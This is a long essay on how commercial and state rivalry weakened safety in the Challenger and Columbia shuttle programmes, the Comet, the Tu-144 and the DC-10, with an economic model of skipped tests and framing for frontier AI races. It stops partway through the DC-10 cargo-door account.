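# Competition and safety failures in aircraft, cars, medicines and social media, and what they imply for AI

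## How rivalry can weaken safety, and how to tell when it did

Companies that compete for the same customers often race to release a new product first. The race usually brings buyers lower prices and faster improvement. But sometimes a company in a hurry shortens a test, reduces a design margin or softens a warning, and people die. Investigators, journalists and courts have described this happening with jet airliners, small cars, painkillers, social media platforms and driverless cars. Researchers now raise the same worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the few firms that compete to build them.

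It is hard to prove that rivalry weakened safety, because a company with a rival also has shareholders, a budget, a regulator and engineers who can be wrong, and any of these may explain a missing test. Competitive pressure also differs from production pressure. Competitive pressure is what a firm expects to lose to a rival if it delays, redesigns or withdraws a product. Production pressure is the pressure inside an organisation to keep to schedule and budget, whatever its source. A rival can create production pressure, but so can a legislature that wants results from a programme it funds.

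### Why a firm with a rival may skip a test

A safeguard is any test, design margin, backup, warning or review meant to prevent harm, and most safeguards take time. A delay mainly postpones sales if a firm has no rivals, but if a rival is close behind, customers buy from the rival instead, and some never come back. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what the first mover, the firm that reaches a market before its rivals, may gain: patents or trade secrets, early access to scarce staff and materials, and customers who find it costly to switch.

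Buyers often cannot see how much safer a delay has made a product, so the firm is less likely to win back the sales it lost by waiting. As Askell and colleagues point out, no passenger can judge the safety of aviation software. Unsafe products can also harm people who never bought them, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes, and a firm that does not pay for that harm has little financial reason to take it into account.

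In an invented example, a firm can delay a new product by six months to run one more test, which would cut the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%. A disaster would do $20 billion of damage, of which the firm would bear $5 billion in compensation, repairs and lost business. The delay would cost the firm $50 million in lost sales if it had no rival, and $300 million if it had one.

| | No rival | Rival close behind |
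|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay to the firm | $50 million | $300 million |
| Expected saving to the firm (2% of $5 billion) | $100 million | $100 million |
| Expected saving to everyone (2% of $20 billion) | $400 million | $400 million |
| What a profit-seeking firm does | runs the test | skips the test |

The test is equally good in both columns, and only the price of waiting has changed. The public would still gain from it in the race, since $400 million exceeds $300 million. The true cost to society is probably lower than $300 million, because much of that sum is money that moves from one firm to the other. (If the rival's product is just as dangerous and its extra sales raise the chance of a disaster there, the gain shrinks.)

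The rival faces the same calculation. Suppose a delay costs each firm only $50 million if both delay. Then each would gain a net $50 million if both ran the test but lose a net $200 million if it ran the test alone, so neither wants to go first. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and it is also at the core of the formal models of AI races.

### What liability, certification and reputation change

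If delay would cost the firm $300 million, it will run the test only if its own share of the damage from a disaster exceeds $15 billion, since 2% of $15 billion is $300 million. Liability law can raise that share. If a court made the firm pay for all $20 billion of damage, the test would be worth $400 million to the firm, which would then run it even in a race.

But a firm cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so liability is weakest for very large disasters. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models accidents in which the party at fault owns less than the harm it might cause. If the invented firm is worth $8 billion, it can lose at most $8 billion. The test is then worth at most $160 million to it, so it skips the test whatever the law says about damages.

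Certification, the regulator's approval a firm needs before it can sell its product, reduces the cost of delay. If the regulator demands the same test from both firms, neither can take the other's customers by skipping it, and the cost of delay falls from $300 million back towards $50 million. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies do not all race to the bottom on safety, since speed is worth a great deal to them too. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces have together raised the minimum level of safety. They add that a regulator who cannot measure a product's risk may set the standard too high or too low, which is a serious limit with any new technology.

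Reputation can change both numbers. If a disaster would also drive away $11 billion of future business, the firm's share rises to $16 billion and the test becomes worth $320 million to the firm, just enough to justify its cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) rely partly on this effect when they argue that many firms would make their products safer even without liability, because their sales may fall if their products hurt customers. Having a rival helps here, because a monopoly's customers have nowhere else to go after an accident.

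Rivalry can also reward safety before any accident if buyers can observe which products are safer. Suppose a trusted rating tells customers which of the two products has passed the test, and the tested one wins back $220 million of the sales lost to delay. The net cost of waiting drops to $80 million, less than the $100 million the firm saves by testing, so it runs the test despite having a rival. The argument depends heavily on what buyers know. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, liability law would have no useful function in a perfectly working market, but only if consumers fully understand the risks. Polinsky and Shavell themselves allow that liability may be worth its cost where market forces and regulation are weak.

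Being first is not always an advantage, either. A later firm can learn from the leader's research, customers and dealings with regulators, and some of the economists Askell and colleagues cite think these benefits often outweigh those of moving first. A figure like the $300 million therefore has to be established in each case. But managers act on the loss they *expect*, and they can be wrong about it.

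### Four questions to ask of each case

In real cases nobody hands the historian a table. Four questions take its place:

1. Did a rival's move change a decision?
2. Did that decision weaken a safeguard?
3. Did the weakened safeguard contribute to the harm?
4. Would the harm have happened without the rival?

Dated documents can often establish whether a rival's move changed a decision. For example, board minutes might show that a firm dropped a planned new design because a competitor had launched a product weeks earlier. Establishing whether the decision weakened a safeguard requires comparing it with the earlier plan or with what the firm did on other products. Accident investigators usually establish the link between the weakened safeguard and the harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety researchers trace accidents to a combination of factors and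 often find no single root cause, which is why we use the word "contribute" for that link.

The hardest question to answer, even with perfect records, is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the firm in the invented example skips the test because of its rival, the risk of disaster rises from 1% to 3%. If a disaster then follows, there is still a one-in-three chance that it would have happened even with the test. Real investigators do not know these percentages, and because they work backwards from the disaster, every omitted precaution looks decisive. Studying only disasters also leaves out the races that ended safely.

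Four other explanations compete with rivalry, and each can produce the same skipped test at a firm that has no competitor at all.

The most innocent explanation is that the engineers do not understand the new technology. If they believe the risk is already 1%, they will see no reason to pay for the test, however cheap it is. Evidence that the whole profession, including rivals and regulators, shared their belief would support this explanation.

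Cutting costs for shareholders can weaken safety because the savings come before any disaster does. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit sees a $50 million saving now and gives less weight to a disaster that may come in ten years, under someone else. If the firm cut the same corners in markets where no competitor threatened it, that is a sign that shareholder pressure, rather than rivalry, was the cause.

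A weak regulator explains why nobody stopped the firm, but not why the firm wanted to hurry, so weak regulation and rivalry can both be causes of the same failure. Weak regulation replaces rivalry as the explanation only if the firm would have done the minimum the rules allowed even without rivals.

The last of the four is normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safety norms because nothing bad has happened yet. Unlike in the other three, nobody calculates the trade-off. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

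### *Challenger* and gradual drift

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. After NASA, the US space agency, challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Columbia Magazine).

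The first explanation was that managers knew the danger and deliberately put the schedule first. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). She had expected *Challenger* to fit it, but after studying archived NASA and contractor documents, she concluded that the disaster "resulted from mistake, not misconduct".

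The drift she reconstructed began in 1977. When a booster came back damaged, the engineers first treated the damage as a heightened risk. They then looked for a cause, usually found one peculiar to that flight, fixed it, and reclassified the problem as acceptable. Most flights returned with no booster damage, which seemed to confirm the fix. Each decision widened the range of damage that the group would tolerate the next time. Because the shuttle had 60 million parts, senior reviewers depended on the same engineers for their information, so they did not step in. After the accident two investigators, neither of them an engineer, plotted temperature against booster damage for every launch and found a clear correlation. Nobody in the group had drawn that chart, which suggests that they had little idea of the odds and were not knowingly gambling with the cold.

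In this account, production pressure influenced the group's decisions, though not through conscious choice. Worry about cost and schedule kept the group from stopping flights for the long tests that might have explained the damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in June 1986, documented how heavy the pressure was. NASA aimed for 24 flights a year by 1990, though the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. Some contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more.

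Congress's investigators were harsher. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found that NASA and Thiokol engineers had recognised the faulty seal in time to redesign it, and that schedule and cost had taken priority over flight safety. The committee also thought that one NASA manager might have broken the reporting rules, whereas Vaughan found that managers had followed them. Although these findings sound closer to a deliberate trade-off, the committee also concluded that the technical managers had failed to understand or fully accept how serious the problem was. People cannot knowingly accept a risk they do not believe in, so Vaughan's reading holds up better on the central point.

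Although NASA is a government agency, it had a commercial rival at the time of the *Challenger* disaster. The shuttle carried satellites for paying customers, and Eric Hanushek (1985), deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office, told a Senate subcommittee ten months before the accident that the European firm Arianespace was the shuttle's "major current competitor". Arianespace's Ariane rocket was due to launch nine of that year's 21 communications satellites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success*, and NASA wanted to hold its price down to compete.

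That rivalry could plausibly have affected the launch schedule. By Hanushek's figures, a shuttle flight cost $258 million at 12 flights a year, with all capital costs included, and $150 million at 24. NASA could not raise its price, so it had one more reason to fly often. But it had planned to do so before Ariane was taking its customers. In the 1970s it had sold the shuttle to Congress as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself through frequent flights. In Vaughan's reconstruction, no decision about the boosters depended on anything Arianespace did. Rivalry probably added to the pressure on NASA, but the evidence that it changed the outcome is weak.

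The shuttle *Columbia* is the cleaner comparison, because NASA was no longer in the business of launching private satellites when it was lost. President Reagan had ended that role in a statement of 15 August 1986, published by the Reagan Library. In 2003, seventeen years after *Challenger*, a piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the accident investigation, reports in *System Effects* that the same drift had occurred. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, the shuttles had returned safely, and engineers had come to regard the strikes as routine. NASA also still had schedules to meet, partly to secure its annual funding from Congress. Production pressure and normalization of deviance can evidently destroy a spacecraft even without commercial competition.

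It remains uncertain how common drift is compared with deliberate trade-offs. Executives in a famous American price-fixing case admitted they had known they were breaking the law, but Vaughan cites a study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. The difference matters for remedies, because raising the invented firm's share of a disaster's cost from $5 billion to $20 billion will influence managers who are weighing costs and benefits but will have little effect on those who believe the danger has already passed.

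Drift also makes rivalry harder to detect. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how production pressure at NASA gradually reversed the burden of proof, until those who urged caution had to show that a launch was unsafe. A competitor can create that pressure for years without being mentioned in any meeting, so the lack of a memo about the rival is weak evidence that it played no part. Better evidence comes from comparing how the organisation behaves before and after the rival has gone, as in the case of *Columbia*.

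## The first jet airliner: the de Havilland Comet, 1949 to 1958

The British-made de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, killing 56 people. The inquiry's evidence points more to ignorance than to haste, at least until the first of those two crashes, even though de Havilland had set out to be first.

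Rivalry with the United States shaped the project. By 1939 the American Douglas DC-3 was carrying 90% of the world's airline passengers. Smithsonian Magazine's *Comet's Tale* reports that this figure worried the wartime committee, led by Lord Brabazon, that studied Britain's prospects in postwar aviation. De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the war. Its chief designer later testified that the firm wanted to build an airliner "a step ahead of the current type" rather than another conventional one.

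Design work on the Comet had begun by September 1946. Four months later the government and the state airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), ordered the aircraft without waiting for a prototype. The Comet first flew in July 1949, two weeks before a competitor, the Avro Jetliner, which never reached production. Passenger service began on 2 May 1952, after nearly three more years of testing and training, so the timetable was not obviously rushed. The Comet cut the London to Johannesburg journey from 36 hours to 23, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair*.

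### Why the cabins broke

To carry a worthwhile load at jet speed, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, and its structure had to be as light as possible. The air at that height is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside. The difference, 8.25 pounds per square inch, was about 50% greater than in other airliners. On every flight the metal skin stretched as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it came down.

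Metal that can carry a heavy steady load for years may still break under a lighter load that comes and goes. Engineers call this fatigue. A small crack forms and grows a little with each cycle of loading, until the remaining metal suddenly breaks. The closer the stress comes to the metal's breaking point, the fewer cycles this takes.

Stress is also uneven around a hole in a stretched sheet. The load that the missing metal would have carried passes around the hole and concentrates at any tight corner. De Havilland calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin near the Comet's window corners, less than half the roughly 65,000 at which the alloy would break. Investigators later estimated that the stress at the very edge was about 43,000, two thirds of the breaking point.

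On 10 January 1954 the Comet that had opened the passenger service broke up near the island of Elba while climbing out of Rome, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another Comet climbing out of Rome fell into the sea near Naples, killing 21. The main account of both accidents is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The Court, under Lord Cohen, concluded that fatigue had burst the Elba aircraft's cabin. It could say only that the same cause was possible at Naples, where the water was too deep to recover more than a little wreckage. (Another Comet had broken up near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43. An Indian court blamed a violent thunderstorm, and Cohen's Court saw no sufficient reason to doubt it.)

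The Court traced the failure to high stress around the corners of the Comet's windows and other openings. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* points out that the Elba aircraft first split at an opening in the cabin roof for radio aerials, so the popular explanation that the Comet crashed because it had square passenger windows is only roughly right. New Atlas' *The Comet, the 707, and the disaster that shaped the Jet Age* goes too far in treating that explanation as a myth, because the Court did find high stress at window corners, and the aerials sat behind windows of their own.

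### The test that misled de Havilland

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure. Its engineers believed that a cabin that survived this would never fail from fatigue in normal use, and the Air Registration Board, which certified British airliners, agreed. The engineers pressurised a 26-foot front section of cabin about 30 times to between one and two times working pressure, then another 2,000 times to slightly above working pressure.

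Doubts about this reasoning arose around the middle of 1952, just after the Comet entered service. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed that cabins should also survive 15,000 repeated loadings at a pressure above the working level, to allow for differences in strength between supposedly identical cabins.

That July, De Havilland resumed testing its old front fuselage section and pressurised it about 16,000 more times, though only to the working pressure, until the skin cracked at a window corner. Because the firm wanted the Comet to last 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800, it took the result as proof of an ample safety margin.

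But the section was no longer like the cabins in service. Twice the working pressure had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, by an amount too small to see. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin returned to its original size and squeezed the stretched metal. Every later pressurisation had to overcome that squeeze before it could pull on the metal, so the peak stress at the corners was lower than in a new cabin. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls this process cold-working and describes the reuse of the section as the "significant misstep".

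After the Naples crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's research laboratory at Farnborough, put a complete Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to simulate more flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of 1,830 further flights.

| Cabin | Highest earlier test pressure | Pressurisations before it failed |
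|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 2 times working pressure | about 16,000, after 2,000 in earlier tests |
| Aircraft in the Farnborough tank | 1.33 times | about 3,060 |
| Elba aircraft | 1.33 times | 1,290 |
| Naples aircraft | 1.33 times | 900 |

Both lost aircraft had passed a fresh pressure test at 1.33 times working pressure within about two months of breaking up. A single test of this kind shows that a cabin is strong at the time, but gives little information about how many more flights it can withstand.

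The overload may not account for the whole gap. The Court's technical assessors noted that de Havilland had closed off its front section with a stiff bulkhead close to the windows, and that this might have changed the stresses around them. Identical structures under high stress can also differ in fatigue life by a factor of nine or more, so testing a single specimen could not have settled the question.

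De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the inquiry he had known that the earlier overload might lengthen the test section's life, but had thought 16,000 cycles so far beyond what any Comet had flown that it did not matter. The Court found this reasonable given what engineers then knew. His evidence still complicates the claim that nobody could have known, because he knew of the effect but underestimated it. Testing a second, unused section would have exposed the mistake. The FAA notes that British rules have, since 1956, required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that has not been through strength tests.

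### Back in service without a cause

BOAC suspended its Comet flights as soon as it heard about the crash off Elba. A committee from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board then looked for anything that might have caused it. The committee considered fatigue mainly in the wing, where a prototype had cracked under test, and decided that fire was the most likely cause. The faulty cabin test also misdirected the search, because de Havilland's designers believed its repeated loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin and so did not suspect it.

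The Air Safety Board, a separate panel that advised the minister, acknowledged on 5 March that nobody had yet found a satisfactory explanation for the Elba crash, and that Elba and Calcutta might have had a common cause. It still saw no justification for restricting the Comet, since engineers had modified every part they suspected. As at NASA before *Challenger*, anyone who wanted to keep the aircraft on the ground had to prove that it was unsafe.

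The minister, Alan Lennox-Boyd, announced the return to service on 8 March, and the first passengers flew on 23 March. The Royal Navy was still raising wreckage. It recovered the engines and the centre of the wing a week after the announcement, and the front of the fuselage on 3 April, five days before the Naples crash.

The Court blamed nobody for this decision. Both advisory boards had recommended it, the experts had dealt with every danger they could think of, and no country routinely grounded an aircraft type after one unexplained accident. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because the Air Safety Board had just conceded that there might have been two such accidents.

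The Court's report does not discuss commercial pressure, so the evidence for it is circumstantial. De Havilland had a lot at stake. Time's *Comet on the Bench* reported that fourteen more Comets were over half finished in 1954, and that the firm was just starting on eleven orders, worth $25 million, for a larger model. Three of those were for Pan American, the only US airline that had ever ordered foreign aircraft. Politicians also wanted the Comet back. In the 8 March debate (Hansard, 1954), Lennox-Boyd congratulated the technical bodies on the "speed" of their work, and an opposition speaker argued that Britain's airliners helped to sell its other exports. Nobody in the exchange after the announcement asked what had caused the crash.

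The advisers were not wholly independent either. Brabazon, who had led the wartime committee, now chaired the Air Registration Board and sat on the Air Safety Board. Manufacturers and airlines each had four of the eighteen seats on the Air Registration Board.

Some evidence points the other way. BOAC grounded the fleet without being ordered to, and promised "a minute and unhurried technical examination", as The Spectator's *The Comet* (1954) reported. Sir Arnold Hall, a member of the Air Safety Board, directed the Farnborough laboratory that later found the fault and had no obvious interest in selling Comets. Customers were not pressing for more caution, and some who had booked on Comets waited for them to return rather than fly in other aircraft, according to The Spectator (1954).

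Keeping the Comets on the ground for a few more weeks after the Elba accident might not have saved the Naples passengers, because the same investigation might well have ended in the same decision to resume flights. Farnborough turned its attention to the cabin largely because the two accidents were similar, and the decisive piece of the Elba wreckage was not recovered until August. If somebody had thought of testing a whole cabin in January, the result could have come before flights resumed. The Comets were grounded for about ten weeks after Elba, and the later tank test took just under ten weeks, from Hall's order on 18 April to the bursting of the cabin on 24 June.

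### What Boeing and Douglas gained by coming later

The Comet did not return to airline service until October 1958, in a larger version, the Comet 4. It flew the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October, and the Boeing 707 followed on 26 October. The three-week lead gave the Comet little advantage because airlines had been ordering American jets for three years. Pan American had ordered 20 Boeing 707s and 25 Douglas DC-8s in October 1955, and BOAC later chose the 707 to succeed its Comets.

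Much of the American advantage came from improved jet engines rather than from the Comet's accidents. Douglas deliberately waited for newer engines before designing a bigger aircraft. According to New Atlas, the 707 could carry 181 passengers for 3,000 miles, while the first Comet had a range of 1,500 miles and carried 36 passengers on its opening flight. An undamaged reputation would not have closed that gap, but it would have given de Havilland four more years to sell Comets before its rivals arrived.

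De Havilland published what it had learned from the accidents and discussed it with foreign organisations. Aerossurance judges that this benefited the whole industry, particularly the next generation of aircraft. It also illustrates the second mover's advantage, since competitors could learn from accidents that had killed de Havilland's passengers and lost the company years of sales. Boeing also knew what worried its customers, so it dropped five giant blades into a pressurised 707 fuselage to show that the cabin would leak rather than burst.

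That demonstration reflected fail-safe design, which assumes that parts will crack. A fail-safe aircraft gives the load another path around a broken part and has barriers that stop or turn a spreading crack, so that one failure does not destroy the aircraft. De Havilland had instead built the Comet on the safe-life principle, under which engineers estimate how many flights each critical part can survive and repair or replace it before it reaches that number. This method depends on an accurate estimate, and the Comet's was wrong by roughly a factor of ten.

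Fail-safe design often adds weight or complexity. De Havilland had been trying to make the Comet as light as possible, and more powerful engines probably made the extra weight easier for Boeing to accept. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) list the Comet as the milestone that made the industry generally aware that airframes have a limited fatigue life and that fail-safe design matters. The accidents cannot explain all of Boeing's design, because the 707's prototype appeared in 1954, before the Court had reported.

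Fixing the known weakness would not have been enough. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, but its fuselage cracked at rivet holes instead in tests, as photographs in the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* show. Regulators now require "damage tolerance", which combines the two principles. The aircraft must survive a given amount of damage until the next inspection finds it.

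### How much was rivalry to blame?

American competition affected de Havilland's decision to build a jet, but the case for blaming competition fails on the second of the four questions, whether that decision weakened a safeguard. De Havilland tested its cabin well beyond the rules, and the regulator shared its mistaken belief about fatigue. De Havilland may have reused the old front section to save money or time, but nothing in the Court's report suggests this.

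The harm would probably have happened without the rival, though rivalry could have mattered by bringing the launch forward. The first firm to use a new technology meets its unknown failures before anyone else, which may also be true of frontier AI. A firm without competitors might have entered service later, when engineers understood pressurised cabins better. But nobody in 1952 knew of any reason to wait, and even a Comet launched two years later might have passed the same misleading test, because the rule about unused cabins came only in response to the accidents.

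Returning the Comet to service before anyone had found the cause of the earlier crash did weaken a safeguard, and the 21 people who died near Naples would not have been flying that night if the fleet had stayed grounded. But there was no move by a rival to respond to. In March 1954 no competitor had a jet in airline service, and Boeing was developing its prototype as a military transport and tanker. De Havilland may well have feared losing the Pan American order, but the cost of an idle fleet and the government's pride in the Comet would have favoured resuming flights even with no American jet in prospect. On this evidence, production pressure is likely and competitive pressure is unproven. A letter or minute that mentioned Boeing or Pan American during the ten weeks the fleet was grounded would considerably strengthen the case for rivalry.

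## Supersonic and wide-body airliners, 1962 to 1979

The Soviet Union built its supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, to outdo a rival aircraft, whereas no document links the Comet's return to service to an American rival. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to develop Concorde, which would carry passengers at about twice the speed of sound. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already decreed that a Soviet aircraft must surpass theirs. Howard Moon's history of the Tu-144 dates the decree to 1961, according to the Publishers Weekly review *Soviet SST*.

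A few years later the American manufacturers McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed competed to sell very similar three-engined jets, and a faulty cargo door on one of them led to 346 deaths. Unlike the supersonic race, which states ran, this was a contest between firms, and the pressure on safety came at a different point.

### The Tu-144 and its deadline

RFE/RL's *Soviet Icarus* reports that the Kremlin ordered the Tu-144 to fly by 1968. The main motive was prestige. In the BBC's *The Tu 144 story* (2017), David Kaminski-Morrow of the aviation publisher Flight Global explains that early success in space had convinced Soviet leaders they could compete with prestigious Western projects. But Soviet engine technology was years behind, so the state turned to spying. Klein's *The Cold War Race to Build the Concorde* (2016) describes agents who took thousands of documents from Concorde's manufacturers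 and smuggled some out as microfilm in toothpaste tubes.

The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, the last day of its deadline. The flight lasted 38 minutes and came about two months before Concorde's. In June 1969 the Tu-144 became the first airliner to fly faster than sound. HistoryNet attributes both firsts partly to a shortened testing programme. Valery Benderov, whose father was the lead flight engineer on one of the aircraft, later said that the first plans dated from 1965 and that three years was "a very short time for such a machine".

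The early first flight did not lead to early airline service. Tupolev extensively redesigned the aircraft after the prototype, adding features such as a pair of small wings behind the cockpit for extra lift. The new version flew at the Paris Air Show on 3 June 1973, straight after Concorde, and was given half as much display time, according to RFE/RL. It climbed steeply, levelled off violently, dived and broke up over the village of Goussainville. The crash killed all six crew members and eight people on the ground.

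Nobody has established the cause of the crash. Klein reports that French and Soviet inquiries blamed the pilot. But a French Mirage fighter had taken off to photograph the Tu-144 in secret, and nobody had warned the Soviet crew, so the pilot may have swerved to avoid it. Other experts think he flew the aircraft harder than its structure could bear. Moon said in a 1996 documentary that he believed the two governments had agreed that the Soviets would keep quiet about the Mirage and the French would not blame structural failure.

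The hurried design contributed to the deaths only if the aircraft was weaker than it should have been. Vladimir Benderov, the flight engineer who died in the crash, had thought it unfinished and "raw", according to his daughter Olga, though she was recalling this long afterwards. If the pilot was straining to outdo Concorde, rivalry still contributed, but through how he flew that afternoon rather than through shortened testing.

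The crash set the programme back by about four years. The Tu-144 carried mail from 1975 but no paying passengers until November 1977, nearly two years after Concorde. In service it had airframe cracks, landing gear trouble, fuel tank failures and alarms that crews could not silence, according to HistoryNet. On 23 May 1978 a fuel line burst during a test flight of a newer model and leaked eight tons of fuel into a wing. Two crew members died in the emergency landing, and the state airline Aeroflot ended the Tu-144's passenger flights soon afterwards. The fleet had made only about a hundred commercial flights.

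### State rivalry and the four questions

Concorde clearly changed a Soviet decision. The 1968 deadline probably weakened safeguards too, although the evidence is mostly later testimony and historians' judgements rather than documented cuts to a test plan. It is much less certain that weakened safeguards contributed to the deaths. The cause of the Paris crash is disputed, and the 1978 fault emerged on a test flight, which is meant to find such faults. Without Concorde there might have been no Tu-144 to crash, but that does not show that a later deadline would have made it safer.

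The Tu-144 faced little commercial pressure, because the Soviet state was both builder and customer and would have lost few sales from a delay. A delay would have hurt Soviet prestige, but concern for prestige could also encourage caution. Once the aircraft was in service, the government kept flights and passenger numbers low, partly because it feared the publicity of another accident. The Tu-144 had two fatal crashes, neither of which killed a paying passenger.

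Concorde's makers allowed almost seven years between its first flight and its first commercial service in January 1976, and it had no fatal crash until July 2000. It was still a commercial failure. The 1967 forecasts were for 200 aircraft, but the manufacturers built 20, and the British and French governments never recovered the billions they had spent. Oil had become expensive by 1976, and Concorde burned a ton of fuel a minute at take-off. Noise rules and protests kept it below the speed of sound over land, and the much larger Boeing 747 had taken over the long-distance market.

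The United States had started its own supersonic project because it feared losing its lead in jet airliners. It then cancelled the project, partly because months of test flights over Oklahoma had shown how disruptive sonic booms were. The fear was misplaced, since the 747 did far better than any supersonic airliner. Competition can therefore put pressure on safety even when winning turns out to be worth very little.

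### The DC-10 against the L-1011

McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 were wide-body jets with an engine under each wing and a third in the tail, and both firms were selling to the same airlines. The DC-10 carried its first passengers in August 1971 and the L-1011 in April 1972. Boeing's 747 was also on sale, and many people believed the market could not support three models. In its later account of the DC-10's door, the FAA calls the contest the "Jumbo Wars" and says that a manufacturer hoping to win needed an aircraft with no problems that might put buyers off.

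It is harder to show that the race hurried the DC-10's design. Later retellings describe a company desperate to beat Lockheed, and even a factory slogan about flying before the rival aircraft had left its hangar. But the American and French accident investigators mention neither a competitor nor a schedule in their conclusions. McDonnell Douglas was also in good financial health. Its profits rose 16% in 1973, and Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* found that aerospace executives thought it inconceivable that the firm would cut corners on safety. (They were hardly neutral, since the industry's reputation was at stake as well.)

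### How an unlocked door could look locked

An airliner's cargo hold is at the same pressure as its cabin. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so in flight the air inside pushed outwards on it and only the latches held it shut. An electric motor drove four hooked latches around rollers on the door sill. The latches had to move past a "centre" point, beyond which pressure on the door could not force them back.

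A ground worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a locking pin behind each latch, closed a small vent in the door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were supposed to hit an obstruction and stop the handle. The vent would then stay open, and the cabin could not build up pressure.

The handle, the vent and the light all relied on one linkage that could bend, although they looked like three separate checks. In tests that the manufacturer ran for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, a force of about 120 pounds fully closed the handle with the pins out of place. The bending metal also touched the switch for the warning light, so the light went out. The results are in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973).

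Losing the door was so dangerous because it could make the cabin floor above collapse. When the door came off, the air in the hold escaped at once while the cabin was still pressurized. Other holds on the DC-10 had vents that let cabin air escape, but the rear hold had none, so the full difference in pressure pushed down on the floor. McDonnell Douglas estimated that badly closed latches could give way at a difference of about 4.5 pounds per square inch, which is roughly 650 pounds on every square foot of floor. The floor collapsed. The cables that controlled the tail and the rear engine ran through its beams, and the cables for the backup controls ran through the same floor.

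### Windsor and the order the FAA did not issue

The first warning came before the DC-10 had carried any passengers. In July 1970 the door blew off during a pressure test, according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009). Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that FAA inspectors knew of the failure and ordered a correction. Airlines then sent McDonnell Douglas more than a hundred reports of trouble closing the door, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's 1976 television programme *Air Safety*. On 30 May 1972 the company recommended thicker wiring for the latch motors, which were getting too little voltage to close the latches properly. In its bulletin, it described the problem as a cause of flight delays, not as a danger.

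Thirteen days later, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear door at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. In Detroit, a ground worker who couldn't close the door handle normally had used his knee. Part of the floor fell into the hold, the rudder jammed and the crew lost control of the rear engine. By luck, nobody was sitting in the lounge above the hold, and enough cables survived for the crew to land. Eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries.

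The FAA's western office had begun work on an airworthiness directive, which has the force of law and grounds any aircraft that misses its deadline. But the agency's head, John Shaffer, telephoned Jackson McGowen, who ran McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division, and they agreed that the company would issue service bulletins instead. A service bulletin is advice from the manufacturer that an airline can postpone or ignore.

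Others later called this a gentleman's agreement. Shaffer defended it on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, saying, "We knew what the problem was, we knew how to fix it." He had expected every aircraft to have the fix by that Friday evening. According to House subcommittee records cited by Time, several were still unmodified eight months later.

One bulletin added a peephole through which ground staff could check a locking pin. The peephole was an inch wide and fifteen feet above the ground. It fogged easily, and staff needed a torch to use it at night. Another bulletin added a support plate to stop the linkage from bending, but McDonnell Douglas did not mark it as urgent. On 6 July the NTSB asked the FAA to require a lock that nobody could force, and vents between the cabin and the rear hold. Shaffer replied the next day that complete venting might not be feasible.

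Ignorance excuses much of what happened to the Comet, but it cannot excuse the handling of the DC-10 after Windsor.

The sharpest warning came from Convair, the General Dynamics division that had designed and built the DC-10's fuselage and doors as a subcontractor. On 27 June 1972 its director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote to his superior that cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years. He added, as quoted in MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane." He dismissed the bulletins as "Bandaid fixes". He argued that even a perfect door would not be enough, because a bomb or a collision could also depressurize the hold and collapse the floor.

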